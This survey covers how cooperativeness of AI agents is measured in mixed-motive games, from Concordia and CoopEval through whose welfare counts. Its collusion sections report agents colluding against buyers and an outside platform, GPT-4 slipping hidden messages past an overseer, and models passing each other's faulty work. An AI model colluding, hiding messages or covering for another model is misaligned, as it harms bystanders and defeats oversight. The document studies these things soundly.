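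The choice of games can change how agents rank, just as the choice of partners can. In Cobben and colleagues' high-stakes scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini 3 Flash in the Prisoner's Dilemma but worse in the Stag Hunt. If a test contains equal numbers of the two games, Claude averages 84% and Gemini about 52%. If fewer than about 16% of the games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, Gemini has the higher average.

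No choice of distribution over partners is neutral. A company might use the partners its agent is likely to meet, while a regulator might give more weight to partners that would try to exploit it. Giving every program on a list equal weight isn't neutral either, because adding ten near-copies of one program changes the average. An average can also hide failures, such as separately trained agents that do well with their own kind but get nothing when paired with each other.

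### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues turn this idea into a detailed protocol in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They start from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To define cooperative intelligence, they add a wide range of co-players and count only goals that bring mutual gains.

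In Concordia, agents built on language models describe in ordinary English what they want to do, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. The researchers build each test as follows:

1. They choose an environment, which they call a substrate. It sets the rules but not who takes part.
2. They choose a strategy for the background players, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or conditional cooperation.
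3. They fill the places in one of two ways. In a resident test, most players are copies of the agent under test and a minority are background players. In a visitor test, the agent joins a majority of background players.
4. They run the scenario and score the agent under test.

A resident test with uncooperative background players shows whether a group of the agent's copies can withstand a few defectors. A visitor test with cooperative background players shows whether the agent can adapt to conventions it didn't help set. Tit for tat's two cooperation rates in the opening example reflect much the same contrast between resident and visitor tests, since a population of 90% tit for tat resembles a resident test.

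Most scenarios are "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that an agent does well only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain. In the 2024 contest that used this protocol, the organisers could therefore rank agents by each agent's own returns. But a selfish agent that is good at spotting such opportunities would also rank highly, so the contest measured something closer to cooperative capability than to cooperative disposition.

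In the five environments, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played small games such as Chicken. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the code around it. The teams did not know which scenarios or partners their agents would face in the final evaluation.

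The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

After the main evaluation of 26 agents, including the baseline, the organisers had five leading entries and the baseline play one another. The table shows how three entries ranked. The first three columns show their ranks in the main evaluation under three different rules. Elo is a rating system from chess, Copeland's method counts how many other agents an agent beats, and ranked pairs gives priority to the clearest victories.

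| Entry | Elo | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final six (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 |

MegaMind, which switched between several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, went from first to last when the field narrowed to strong entries. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with other agents while accounting for its own expected profit. MegaMind's fall may be partly noise, since three other ranking rules placed it fourth in the final, while still ranking taehun_cgcal first.

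The ranking rule affected agents' ranks even when the games and partners stayed the same. In the main evaluation, taehun_cgcal came fourth by Elo but thirteenth under an experimental rule that counted each run of a task separately.

Two teams tried to make their agents recognise copies of themselves, which would help in resident tests but not in visitor tests. The teams came 20th and 23rd by Elo, but a more skilful agent using this approach could get a high average score while treating outsiders badly. Reporting resident and visitor scores separately would reveal this.

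The results are weak evidence about current models, because Gemma 2 sometimes lost track of its goals or produced irrelevant text. The evaluation also covered only 14 new scenarios. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned the agents to those scenarios.

### Melting Pot, the forerunner

Concordia's protocol descends from Melting Pot, a test suite for agents that learn by trial and error in simulated two-dimensional worlds. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot with about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents can seem to improve when they are only overfitting to one another's behaviour. Melting Pot therefore lets agents become familiar with an environment, then tests them there in unfamiliar social situations.

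A later Melting Pot contest showed that a high average score may not reflect cooperative ability. Its 23 teams faced 51 new scenarios, which the organisers had labelled by the cooperative abilities they required. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, estimated seven of these abilities for each entry, along with its chance of success when a given ability was not required. High-scoring entries stood out for doing well in scenarios that did not require these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities in reciprocity and following conventions.

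The winning team reportedly hard-coded its policy for the environments. The ability estimates are rough because few scenarios tested some demands and some labels always occurred together.

### CoopEval: the same models under different rules

The CoopEval experiments, in which newer language models nearly always defected in one-shot dilemmas, test the same models under different games and rules. Tewolde and colleagues argue that in such games an agent's performance can only be measured relative to a population of agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models made over 50,000 decisions in all.

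One of the four dilemmas was the Prisoner's Dilemma. The others were:

- Public Goods, in which three players can pay into a fund that grows by half and is then shared equally
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, both receive the lower price, and the one who named it also takes $2 from the other
- the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest more in the other's business, while the other decides whether to share the returns

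The next table breaks down the models' average payoffs by game, from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation.

| Rules | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repeated, same partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Changing partners, with their own records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
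| Changing partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Repetition worked almost as well as contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Public Goods it recovered only a third of the available gain, while contracts recovered 88%. A tester who used only the Prisoner's Dilemma would miss this difference.

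Payoffs fell in every game when partners changed each round. In the first round, most models defected at least half the time in Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma. They also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies came up in 58% of the models' reasoning. Results were worse when the models saw more of a partner's history. In theory, more history should help because it shows whether a past defection was a justified punishment.

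Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that models may find a contract easier to understand than a long history. He also warns that the experiments tested particular versions of each set of rules. For example, the models had no way to agree on what should count as a bad record, and a reputation system with a shared norm might do better.

Changing partners also reordered the six models. Ranked by its own average payoff, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning came first in repeated play and last with changing partners. Qwen3-30B went from fifth to first. Each average covers only four games, and payoffs vary a lot between games, so the exact order is uncertain.

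*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Most of the language models stayed highly cooperative or became more cooperative when partners were shuffled. Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%, and the largest fall was Gemma's, from 93% to 88%. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions. Its rate is very stable, but perhaps only because its choices don't depend on what its partners do, in which case any partner could exploit it.

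### Do stronger reasoners cooperate less?

Earlier studies, including *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that models trained to reason cooperate less than other models. In CoopEval, however, Gemini 3 Flash defected in the one-shot dilemmas with its reasoning on or off, and so did the non-reasoning model Qwen3-30B.

GPT-4o often cooperated in one-shot play but received the lowest payoff of the six models when repetition, mediation or contracts rewarded cooperation. The newer models' stated reasons for cooperating were usually self-interested. Stronger models may therefore be better at identifying which action benefits them, which would lower their cooperation in one-shot dilemmas and raise it under contracts. A test that used only one of these settings would give a misleading picture of how cooperation changes with capability.

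Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best. Without any change to the rules, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o lost its users. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. A model's rank could also change as the mix of models changed. In one run of Public Goods with contracts, Qwen3-30B began with the second-highest score and ended with the second-lowest.

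### Telling agents how similar they are

Cooperation may also depend on what an agent believes about its partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models before a one-shot game how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

A selfish agent could have a reason to cooperate if it believes that its partner would probably defect too if it defected. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Suppose both players plan to cooperate, and Row believes that if it switches to defecting, Column will do the same with probability b. Row then expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b from defecting. This is less than the 2 it would get from cooperating when b is above 1/2.

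This reasoning is controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, because Row's choice is evidence about Column's. Under causal decision theory, Row should still defect, because Row's choice doesn't cause Column's and defecting is better whatever Column does.

Six of the nine models behaved roughly in line with the calculation. They always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often for the causal reasons just described. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o randomised throughout.

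The models' behavior depended little on where the score came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when the prompt said it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for five of the models and let them play. When the score measured how often two models gave the same answers to questions about moral choices, the models obtained 73% of the gain from cooperation. When it was based on their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they obtained 2%. But when each model judged the similarity itself by reading the other's answers and reasoning on that exam, they obtained 62%, because models tended to overestimate their similarity.

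The models and the game were the same in all three cases, so a cooperation rate for any of these models would mean little unless it were reported with the information the model had received. A dishonest partner could also exploit this by supplying a false score.

### Is cooperativeness a trait or a relation?

Some researchers treat cooperativeness as a trait that stays the same across situations. Tešić and colleagues describe a capability as "an intrinsic property of a system" that should not change with the set of tasks. On this view, the game and the partners affect only how cooperatively the agent behaves, much as a hard exam lowers a student's mark without making the student less able.

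The best evidence that cooperativeness is a trait comes from similarities between related models. In Affonso's study of 25 models, the company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Four leading Claude models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. But all four played against the same fixed programs, so their similar rates show only that they respond similarly to those programs.

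Other results from the study count against a general cooperative trait. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. Cooperation also changed sharply between generations of the same company's models, falling from 50.3% with GPT-4o mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 mini and rising from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. These shifts don't rule out a stable trait within each model, but anyone who upgrades an agent can't assume that the new model will behave like the old one.

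Even a single model's cooperation rate may depend on how the tester presents the game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that changing the prompt's language can sometimes affect behaviour about as much as switching models. It also examines whether reported cooperation rates are partly artefacts of the payoff scale. Changing the units of the payoffs leaves the strategic problem the same, so an agent that reacts to the change is responding to something else.

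The view that cooperativeness is a trait is more convincing if the trait is a pattern of responses rather than a rate of cooperation. If Claude Opus 4.6 responded to every partner's last move as it did in Affonso's study, then after the first round it would cooperate about 93% of the time with a partner that always cooperates and about 5% of the time with one that always defects. Its overall rate would depend partly on the partner, even though its pattern of responses stayed the same.

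The mix of scenarios can also change how agents rank, even if their abilities stay fixed. Suppose agent A succeeds in 90% of scenarios that don't require reciprocity and 30% of those that do, while agent B succeeds in 60% of both (invented figures). A scores 78% overall if a fifth of the scenarios require reciprocity, but 42% if four fifths do. B scores 60% either way, so A ranks above B in the first case and below B in the second.

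To support the trait view, estimates from one set of games and partners would have to predict behaviour in another. Tešić and colleagues found that their ability estimates predicted most entries' scores better than a simple average did, but they did not test whether the estimates carried over to new games and partners. They split the data by blocks of five episodes, not by scenario, so most of the blocks they predicted came from scenarios that had also supplied data for the estimates. A stricter test would hold out whole scenarios, including all their partners.

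## Whose welfare counts

An agent's score can depend on whose payoffs the tester adds up, as well as on the games and partners in the test. Suppose two sellers compete for one buyer. Each seller earns 1, and the buyer gains 10, the difference between what the goods are worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays. If the sellers agree to fix a higher price, each earns 3 and the buyer gains 4. The sellers' total rises from 2 to 6, but the total for all three falls from 12 to 10 because the buyer no longer buys some goods that are worth more to the buyer than they cost to make.

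Suppose also that if only one seller charges the high price, that seller earns 0, the other earns 5 and the buyer gains 6. The sellers then face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the high price is the cooperative move.

| | Counting only the sellers | Counting the buyer too |
|---|---|---|
| Total under competition | 2 | 12 |
| Total under price-fixing | 6 | 10 |
| Is price-fixing a Pareto improvement on competition? | Yes | No |
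| Is competition an avoidable loss? | Yes | No |
| Price of anarchy | 3 | 1 |
| Altruism weight at which a seller matches a high price | 2/3 | 2 |
| Change in total when a seller matches a high price instead of undercutting it | +1 | −1 |

Including the buyer's welfare reverses the result of every definition in the table. A seller that weights the other seller's payoff equally with its own keeps the price high. If it also gives the buyer's payoff equal weight, it undercuts the other seller. It would then keep the price high only if it weighted others' payoffs more than twice as heavily as its own.

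Axelrod's four properties don't protect the buyer either. Two sellers that play tit for tat with their prices have all four, and they form an effective cartel.

Counting the buyer's welfare may not be enough to rank competition above price-fixing. With all three parties counted, the smallest payoff is 3 under price-fixing and 1 under competition, and the product of the payoffs is 36 under price-fixing and 10 under competition, so both welfare functions rank price-fixing higher. If the buyer represents ten customers who share the gains equally, the smallest payoff is 0.4 under price-fixing and 1 under competition, and the product is also higher under competition. A tester therefore has to decide whether ten people who use one shopping agent count as one or as ten.

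### Formal definitions of collusion

Collusion is cooperation among some agents that benefits them at the expense of others. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal version for games in which players may see only part of what is happening. It compares two joint policies, each of which specifies a policy for every player. A joint policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to a baseline π if it meets three conditions:

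- There are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and nobody is both.
- Every colluder has a higher expected payoff under π′ than under π.
- Every victim has a lower expected payoff under π′ than under π.

Collusion is strong if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria. In a single round, price-fixing is only weakly collusive, because either seller could gain 2 by undercutting. It is strongly collusive if the sellers meet repeatedly, play Grim and have a discount factor of at least 1/2. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applies only the weak form to language models, because they need not play equilibria.

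Foxabbott and colleagues don't require a secret agreement or an intention to collude, though people usually associate both with collusion, because the victims suffer the same harm either way. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) does require secrecy, and it adds that the agents must depart from the rules the system's designer intended. By that standard, sellers who openly announce a fixed price aren't colluding.

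The definition of weak collusion is broad. Suppose two buyers each gain 2 under the fixed price and 5 under competition. If they boycott the sellers until the cartel breaks up, the boycott is weakly collusive relative to the fixed price. An ordinary supply deal between two companies is also weakly collusive if it causes a third company to lose its contract. The definition doesn't require total welfare to fall, so a regulator who used it would still need a way to identify the harmful cases.

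Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object to the definition on other grounds. They doubt that language models have consistent utilities, and they point out that an agent may be a colluder at one moment and a victim at another. They also think that agents who never communicate are merely coordinating. Their own definition has no payoffs and no named victims. A group of two or more agents colludes if it meets these conditions:

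1. The members have communicated with one another, possibly through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions.
2. The communication leads each of them to take an action that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, regards as harmful.
3. Each member would have acted differently if some piece of that communication had been missing.

Checking the last condition requires rerunning events with a message removed. Rose and colleagues therefore use a weaker version, which only requires the harmful actions to be correlated with the communication. The two approaches give different results in several cases.

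| Case | Weak collusion? | Collusion in the working definition of Rose and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers fix a price by exchanging messages | Yes | Yes, if the outside party regards the high price as harmful |
| Two copies of a model both open with a high price before seeing any others | Yes | No, they haven't communicated |
| Two buyers organise a boycott that breaks a cartel | Yes, relative to the fixed price | Only if the outside party regards the boycott as harmful |
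| Tournament programs lose on purpose so that a teammate wins | No, the losing programs don't gain | Yes, if the organiser regards this as harmful |
| Agents together harm someone who isn't a player | No | Yes |

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI agents that worked together against an outside platform, Hugging Face. Rose and colleagues note that none of the agents was left worse off, so a definition that counts only harm to the players would miss the harm to Hugging Face.

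The two copies are a harder case for Rose and colleagues, whose definition requires communication. As Hammond and colleagues point out, AI agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages, and the buyer pays the high price either way. Communication can also be hard to detect. In an experiment Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. But requiring communication brings the definition closer to antitrust law, which generally requires an agreement.

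### Evidence from pricing software

Pricing software can raise prices without anyone telling it to collude. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with more than one. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) adds that in markets with two competitors, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. This suggests that the algorithms were responding to each other, since software that only predicted demand better should have helped a lone adopter too.

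Other algorithms compete. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a simulated market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices were close to cost in 25 of the 28 pairings.

Language models need much less time to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents saw each other's past prices but couldn't communicate, and they didn't know how demand depended on price. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that profit was important, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. With both prompts, prices rose above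 the competitive level (the Nash equilibrium of a single period). With the first, profits came close to those of a monopolist who owned both firms. GPT-5.2 produced similar results in a later test.

The agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, a response that gradually weakened. In Axelrod's terms, they were provocable and forgiving, which made the high prices last.

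Lee extended the experiment to four firms and to mixtures of models. Each firm used a cheap model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run, and scored profits from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. Profits averaged 79% when all four firms used Claude, 72% when all used Gemini and 24% when all used DeepSeek.

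GPT markets captured none of the extra profit because GPT's prices drifted above the monopoly level, where so many customers stop buying that the sellers lose too. An index based on profit can't distinguish this from competition. To show this, the next table applies the standard formula for buyers' gains to Lee's market at the competitive price, the monopoly price and a still higher price that brings profits back to the competitive level.

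| Price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' total gain | Everyone's total | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.35 | 0% |
| 2.05 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 100% |
| 2.71 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0% |

At a price of 2.71, buyers lose 95% of what they would gain under competition, but the index is 0% in both cases. Lee therefore reports prices as well as profits.

Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the uniform markets, but the mixed markets taken together were not. Gemini opened with the highest prices and pulled other firms' prices up, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek did when they shared a market with it. They priced a few cents below it, and once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. Gemini did more than the other two models to raise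 prices for buyers, yet a tester who counted only the sellers' payoffs would see it making sacrifices for its rivals and might rate it the most cooperative of the three.

The way a company deploys a model also affects how it sets prices. Bichler and colleagues found that models kept prices high when they set a new price every period after seeing the full history of rivals' prices. Models that worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally chose a range of prices to draw from moved toward competition when they faced each other. A tester who examined only the model and its prompt would miss this effect.

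Evidence is mixed on whether telling models not to collude helps. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model sellers explicitly told not to collude ended up 29% below the competitive benchmark. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

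Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department considers longstanding antitrust principles fully applicable to pricing algorithms. The department has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents.

### When less cooperation is better

Buyers benefit when sellers don't cooperate with each other, and auctioneers benefit when bidders don't. According to Hammond and colleagues, some methods for making AI safe also depend on models not cooperating. For example, a developer may have two models check each other's work for faults. If the models pass each other's faulty work, both get better marks and the developer gets worse software. This can happen even when there is no conflict of interest between the models, because they may share a goal that the developer doesn't.

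A high cooperation rate is a good result in some tests and a bad one in others. To deal with this, Mukobi and colleagues designed Welfare Diplomacy around a requirement that skilled play rely more on abilities that promote cooperation among all the players than on other abilities. One way to check a game is to look at its highest-welfare equilibria, which should involve little betrayal and few deals at other players' expense. The original Diplomacy doesn't meet the requirement, because even a temporary alliance hurts the players outside it.

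This requirement protects only the players in the game. A benchmark with two sellers and no buyer would satisfy it even if the sellers fixed prices, because price-fixing is cooperation among all the players. The designer also has to consider who else would be affected if the game were real.

### Agents, principals or everyone affected

There are three obvious candidates for whose welfare should count, and one is the agents themselves. Their objectives are often the easiest to obtain because a developer may have written them down, but these objectives can be a poor measure of anyone's interests. For example, two sales agents that are rewarded for every deal they close may both earn high rewards from deals that both of their clients regret.

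For most negotiations, it is better to count the welfare of the principals, for whom the agents act. But then a person's welfare counts only if that person has an agent. A buyer who uses a shopping agent is a principal, so measured welfare falls when sellers fix prices. A buyer who shops on the same sellers' websites without an agent suffers the same loss, but it isn't counted.

Counting everyone affected avoids this, but it works badly with definitions that require Pareto improvements. Almost any useful agreement makes somebody slightly worse off, even if only a rival who loses a sale. Very few agreements would therefore be Pareto improvements, and an agent that looked only for those would hardly ever act. Definitions that add up payoffs can include many people, since large gains can outweigh small losses, but the tester then has to compare many more people's payoffs.

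A compromise is to judge cooperation by the principals' payoffs and set a limit on the harm to anyone else. With a limit of 2, the sellers in the opening example could not fix the price, because the buyer would lose 6. The limit can't be 0, or it would also forbid ordinary competition for customers.

People can disagree about whose welfare to count even when they agree on what the parties would do. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A joint slowdown could make the companies' customers wait longer for better products and pay more for existing ones. If it also made a disaster less likely, people who never use the products would benefit. A tester who counted only the companies and their customers would leave out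 that benefit, which is the main argument for the slowdown.

### Measuring the welfare of bystanders

Bystanders take no actions in the game, and the designer may have given them no payoffs. In theory, the designer can easily fix this by adding the buyer as a player with only one available action. The other players' best responses stay the same, and so do the equilibria, but the Pareto frontier, total welfare and price of anarchy change. *Colosseum* (2026) measures collusion as regret, the amount by which a group falls short of its cooperative optimum. In the opening example, price-fixing has a regret of 2 if the group includes the buyer. Without the buyer, price-fixing has a regret of 0 and competing has a regret of 4.

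In simulated markets, the researcher can calculate what buyers gain at any price because the researcher chose the demand formula. In real markets, an observer usually has to rely on a substitute such as the seller's margin. Margins show how much more customers are paying but not how many have stopped buying. In Lee's market, the share of customers who buy nothing is 2% at the competitive price and 24% at the monopoly price, and they would not appear in any sales record.

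Rose and colleagues avoid the problem by having an outside party decide which actions are harmful. A tester can then examine cases where nobody could quantify the harm. But a yes-or-no label doesn't show how serious the harm is, so it can't be weighed against the benefits of an agreement. The outside party may also have a stake in the answer. For instance, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may be slow to label high prices harmful.

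A tester can find out whether an agent takes bystanders into account without measuring anyone's welfare. The agent plays two versions of the sellers' game that have the same payoffs for the sellers. In one version, cooperating means sharing delivery vans, which doesn't affect customers. In the other, it means fixing prices, which costs customers 6. An agent that cooperates equally often in both versions gives the customers no weight. One that shares vans but competes on price may care about the customers, or may have learned only that price-fixing is illegal. To separate these explanations, the tester can vary how much the customers lose, or use a harm that no law covers.

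The test covers only the bystanders the tester thought to describe. In a real deployment, an agreement may hurt people unknown to the agents, their principals and the tester, and no choice of welfare function can correct for omitting them.

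## What it takes to measure each definition

Even after a tester has decided whose payoffs count, each definition requires different information. The table is for a tester who can run the agent as often as necessary but knows its objective only if the developer supplies it.

| Definition | Labelled actions? | Known payoffs? | Control of the partners? | Comparable payoffs? | Computed benchmark? | Agent's objective? |
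|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional behaviour | Yes | Not once the actions have labels | Yes, to stage defections | No | No | No |
| Altruism weight | No | Yes | Yes, unless the partner has no move | Yes | No | No, choices reveal a range |
| Pareto-improvement seeking | No | Yes, at least each player's ranking of outcomes | Yes, to make and refuse proposals | No | Yes, a baseline | No |
| Counterfactual comparison | No | Yes | Yes, to see how they would have reacted | Only when adding up several players' payoffs | Yes, the best selfish policy | No |
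| Welfare shortfall | No | Yes | No | Yes, if welfare is a total | Yes, the highest possible welfare | No |
| Collective capability | No | Yes | Yes, to observe agents alone and together | Yes | Yes, the highest welfare and the worst equilibrium | Yes |

A tester can measure conditional behaviour without knowing the payoffs, but someone must first label the actions as cooperative or uncooperative. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method works out the labels from total payoffs, so it needs payoffs that can be compared across agents. Collective capability requires the most information, partly because it measures welfare by the agents' own preferences.

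Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, a suite of 24 mixed-motive games for language models, give formulas for two of the rows. They score conditional behaviour as a difference between two cooperation rates:

reciprocity = cooperation rate after the partner cooperates − cooperation rate after the partner defects

Tit for tat scores 1, while a coin-tosser and an unconditional cooperator both score 0. Based on the rates Affonso reported, Claude Opus 4.6 would score 0.88, GPT-5 Nano 0.01 and Llama 3.3 70B −0.08.

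For welfare, they use the share of the available gain that the players failed to get:

shortfall = (W\* − W) / (W\* − W₀)

Here W is the welfare the players reached, W\* is the highest possible, and W₀ is a reference level such as the result of selfish play. If one player exploits the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shortfall is (6 − 5) / (6 − 2) = 0.25. A tester who saw only this number would think the pair had cooperated fairly well.

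A short match seldom reveals the rule an agent is following. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* compared 20,000 ten-round records of play with four textbook policies. About 95% of the records labelled tit for tat did not fit any of the four exactly, so the label meant only that tit for tat was the closest match.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) avoid this problem by asking a model to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into code. They can run the code on every sequence of moves opponents might make, including those a match would rarely produce. However, a model that plays move by move may not follow the strategy it would have written.

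### Writing scenarios that contain the right game

Many testers describe a game as a story, because agents will rarely see a payoff table in practice. The story may not contain the game the tester intended. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, ran into this problem when they asked crowdworkers and a GPT-3 model to write scenarios. For a Prisoner's Dilemma, the writer had to explain three things:

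- why both parties would rather both cooperate than both defect
- why each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does
- why one party's defection hurts the other

The researchers checked and edited the crowdworkers' scenarios themselves. Three contractors checked the 1,200 scenarios from GPT-3, and the researchers then rechecked 20 per game. They counted a false positive whenever they disagreed with the contractors' majority answer to any checking question.

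| | Sharing games | Punishment | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' scenarios accepted, after editing | 86% | 95% | 58% |
| GPT-3's scenarios accepted | 29% | 74% | 34% |
| False positives in the contractors' checks | 28% | 30% | 85% |

Many of the rejected stories that crowdworkers wrote as Prisoner's Dilemmas actually described Chicken or the Stag Hunt. A selfish agent cooperates in a Stag Hunt if it trusts its partner to do the same, so a tester who mistook the game for a Prisoner's Dilemma would wrongly credit the agent with generosity.

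Chan and colleagues' final dataset has 786 scenarios, including 136 Prisoner's Dilemmas written by GPT-3. If the 85% false positive rate applies to all 136, only about 20 are free of errors, though some of the errors may be minor.

Newer models write much better scenarios. Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 1,816 high-stakes scenarios and kept 1,535 (85%). Two people read 30 of the kept scenarios without seeing the payoffs, and they agreed with each other about which game was being played in 26. The numerical payoffs were in the right order in 1,530 of the 1,535.

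These checks leave some room for error. GPT-5.1 also graded the scenarios it had written. The payoff check covered the numbers attached to each story, but the models saw only the story in the main test.

### Whether agents pursue the stated payoffs

Even in a correctly written game, a choice is hard to interpret if the agent has other aims. In Cobben and colleagues' scenario about autonomous weapons, a model might choose limits on the weapons because it cares about civilians, who aren't players in the game. The choice would then be little evidence of how the model treats the rival state.

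The payoff-scaling experiment tests whether models respond to payoffs as game theory assumes. Two copies of a model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs stated as penalties to minimise. The researchers multiplied every penalty by the same number, between 0.01 and 1,000, which doesn't change the game. They also told each copy either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when told it was cooperative.

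| Model | Range of cooperation rates across scales | Effect of "cooperative" at the two smallest scales | Effect at larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok's highest cooperation rate was more than three times its lowest. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish.

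A simple misreading could produce this pattern, though the data don't establish the cause. Mutual cooperation brought each player a penalty of 2, and mutual defection a penalty of 6. If only one player defected, the defector got no penalty and the cooperator got a penalty of 10. If a model mistook the penalties for rewards, the option labelled "cooperate" would be the selfish one, because it brings 10 instead of 6 when the other player defects and 2 instead of 0 when the other player cooperates. The Chinese and Arabic prompts made this mistake easy by listing penalties but telling the model to maximise a reward. A tester should rule out this misreading before concluding anything about a model's disposition.

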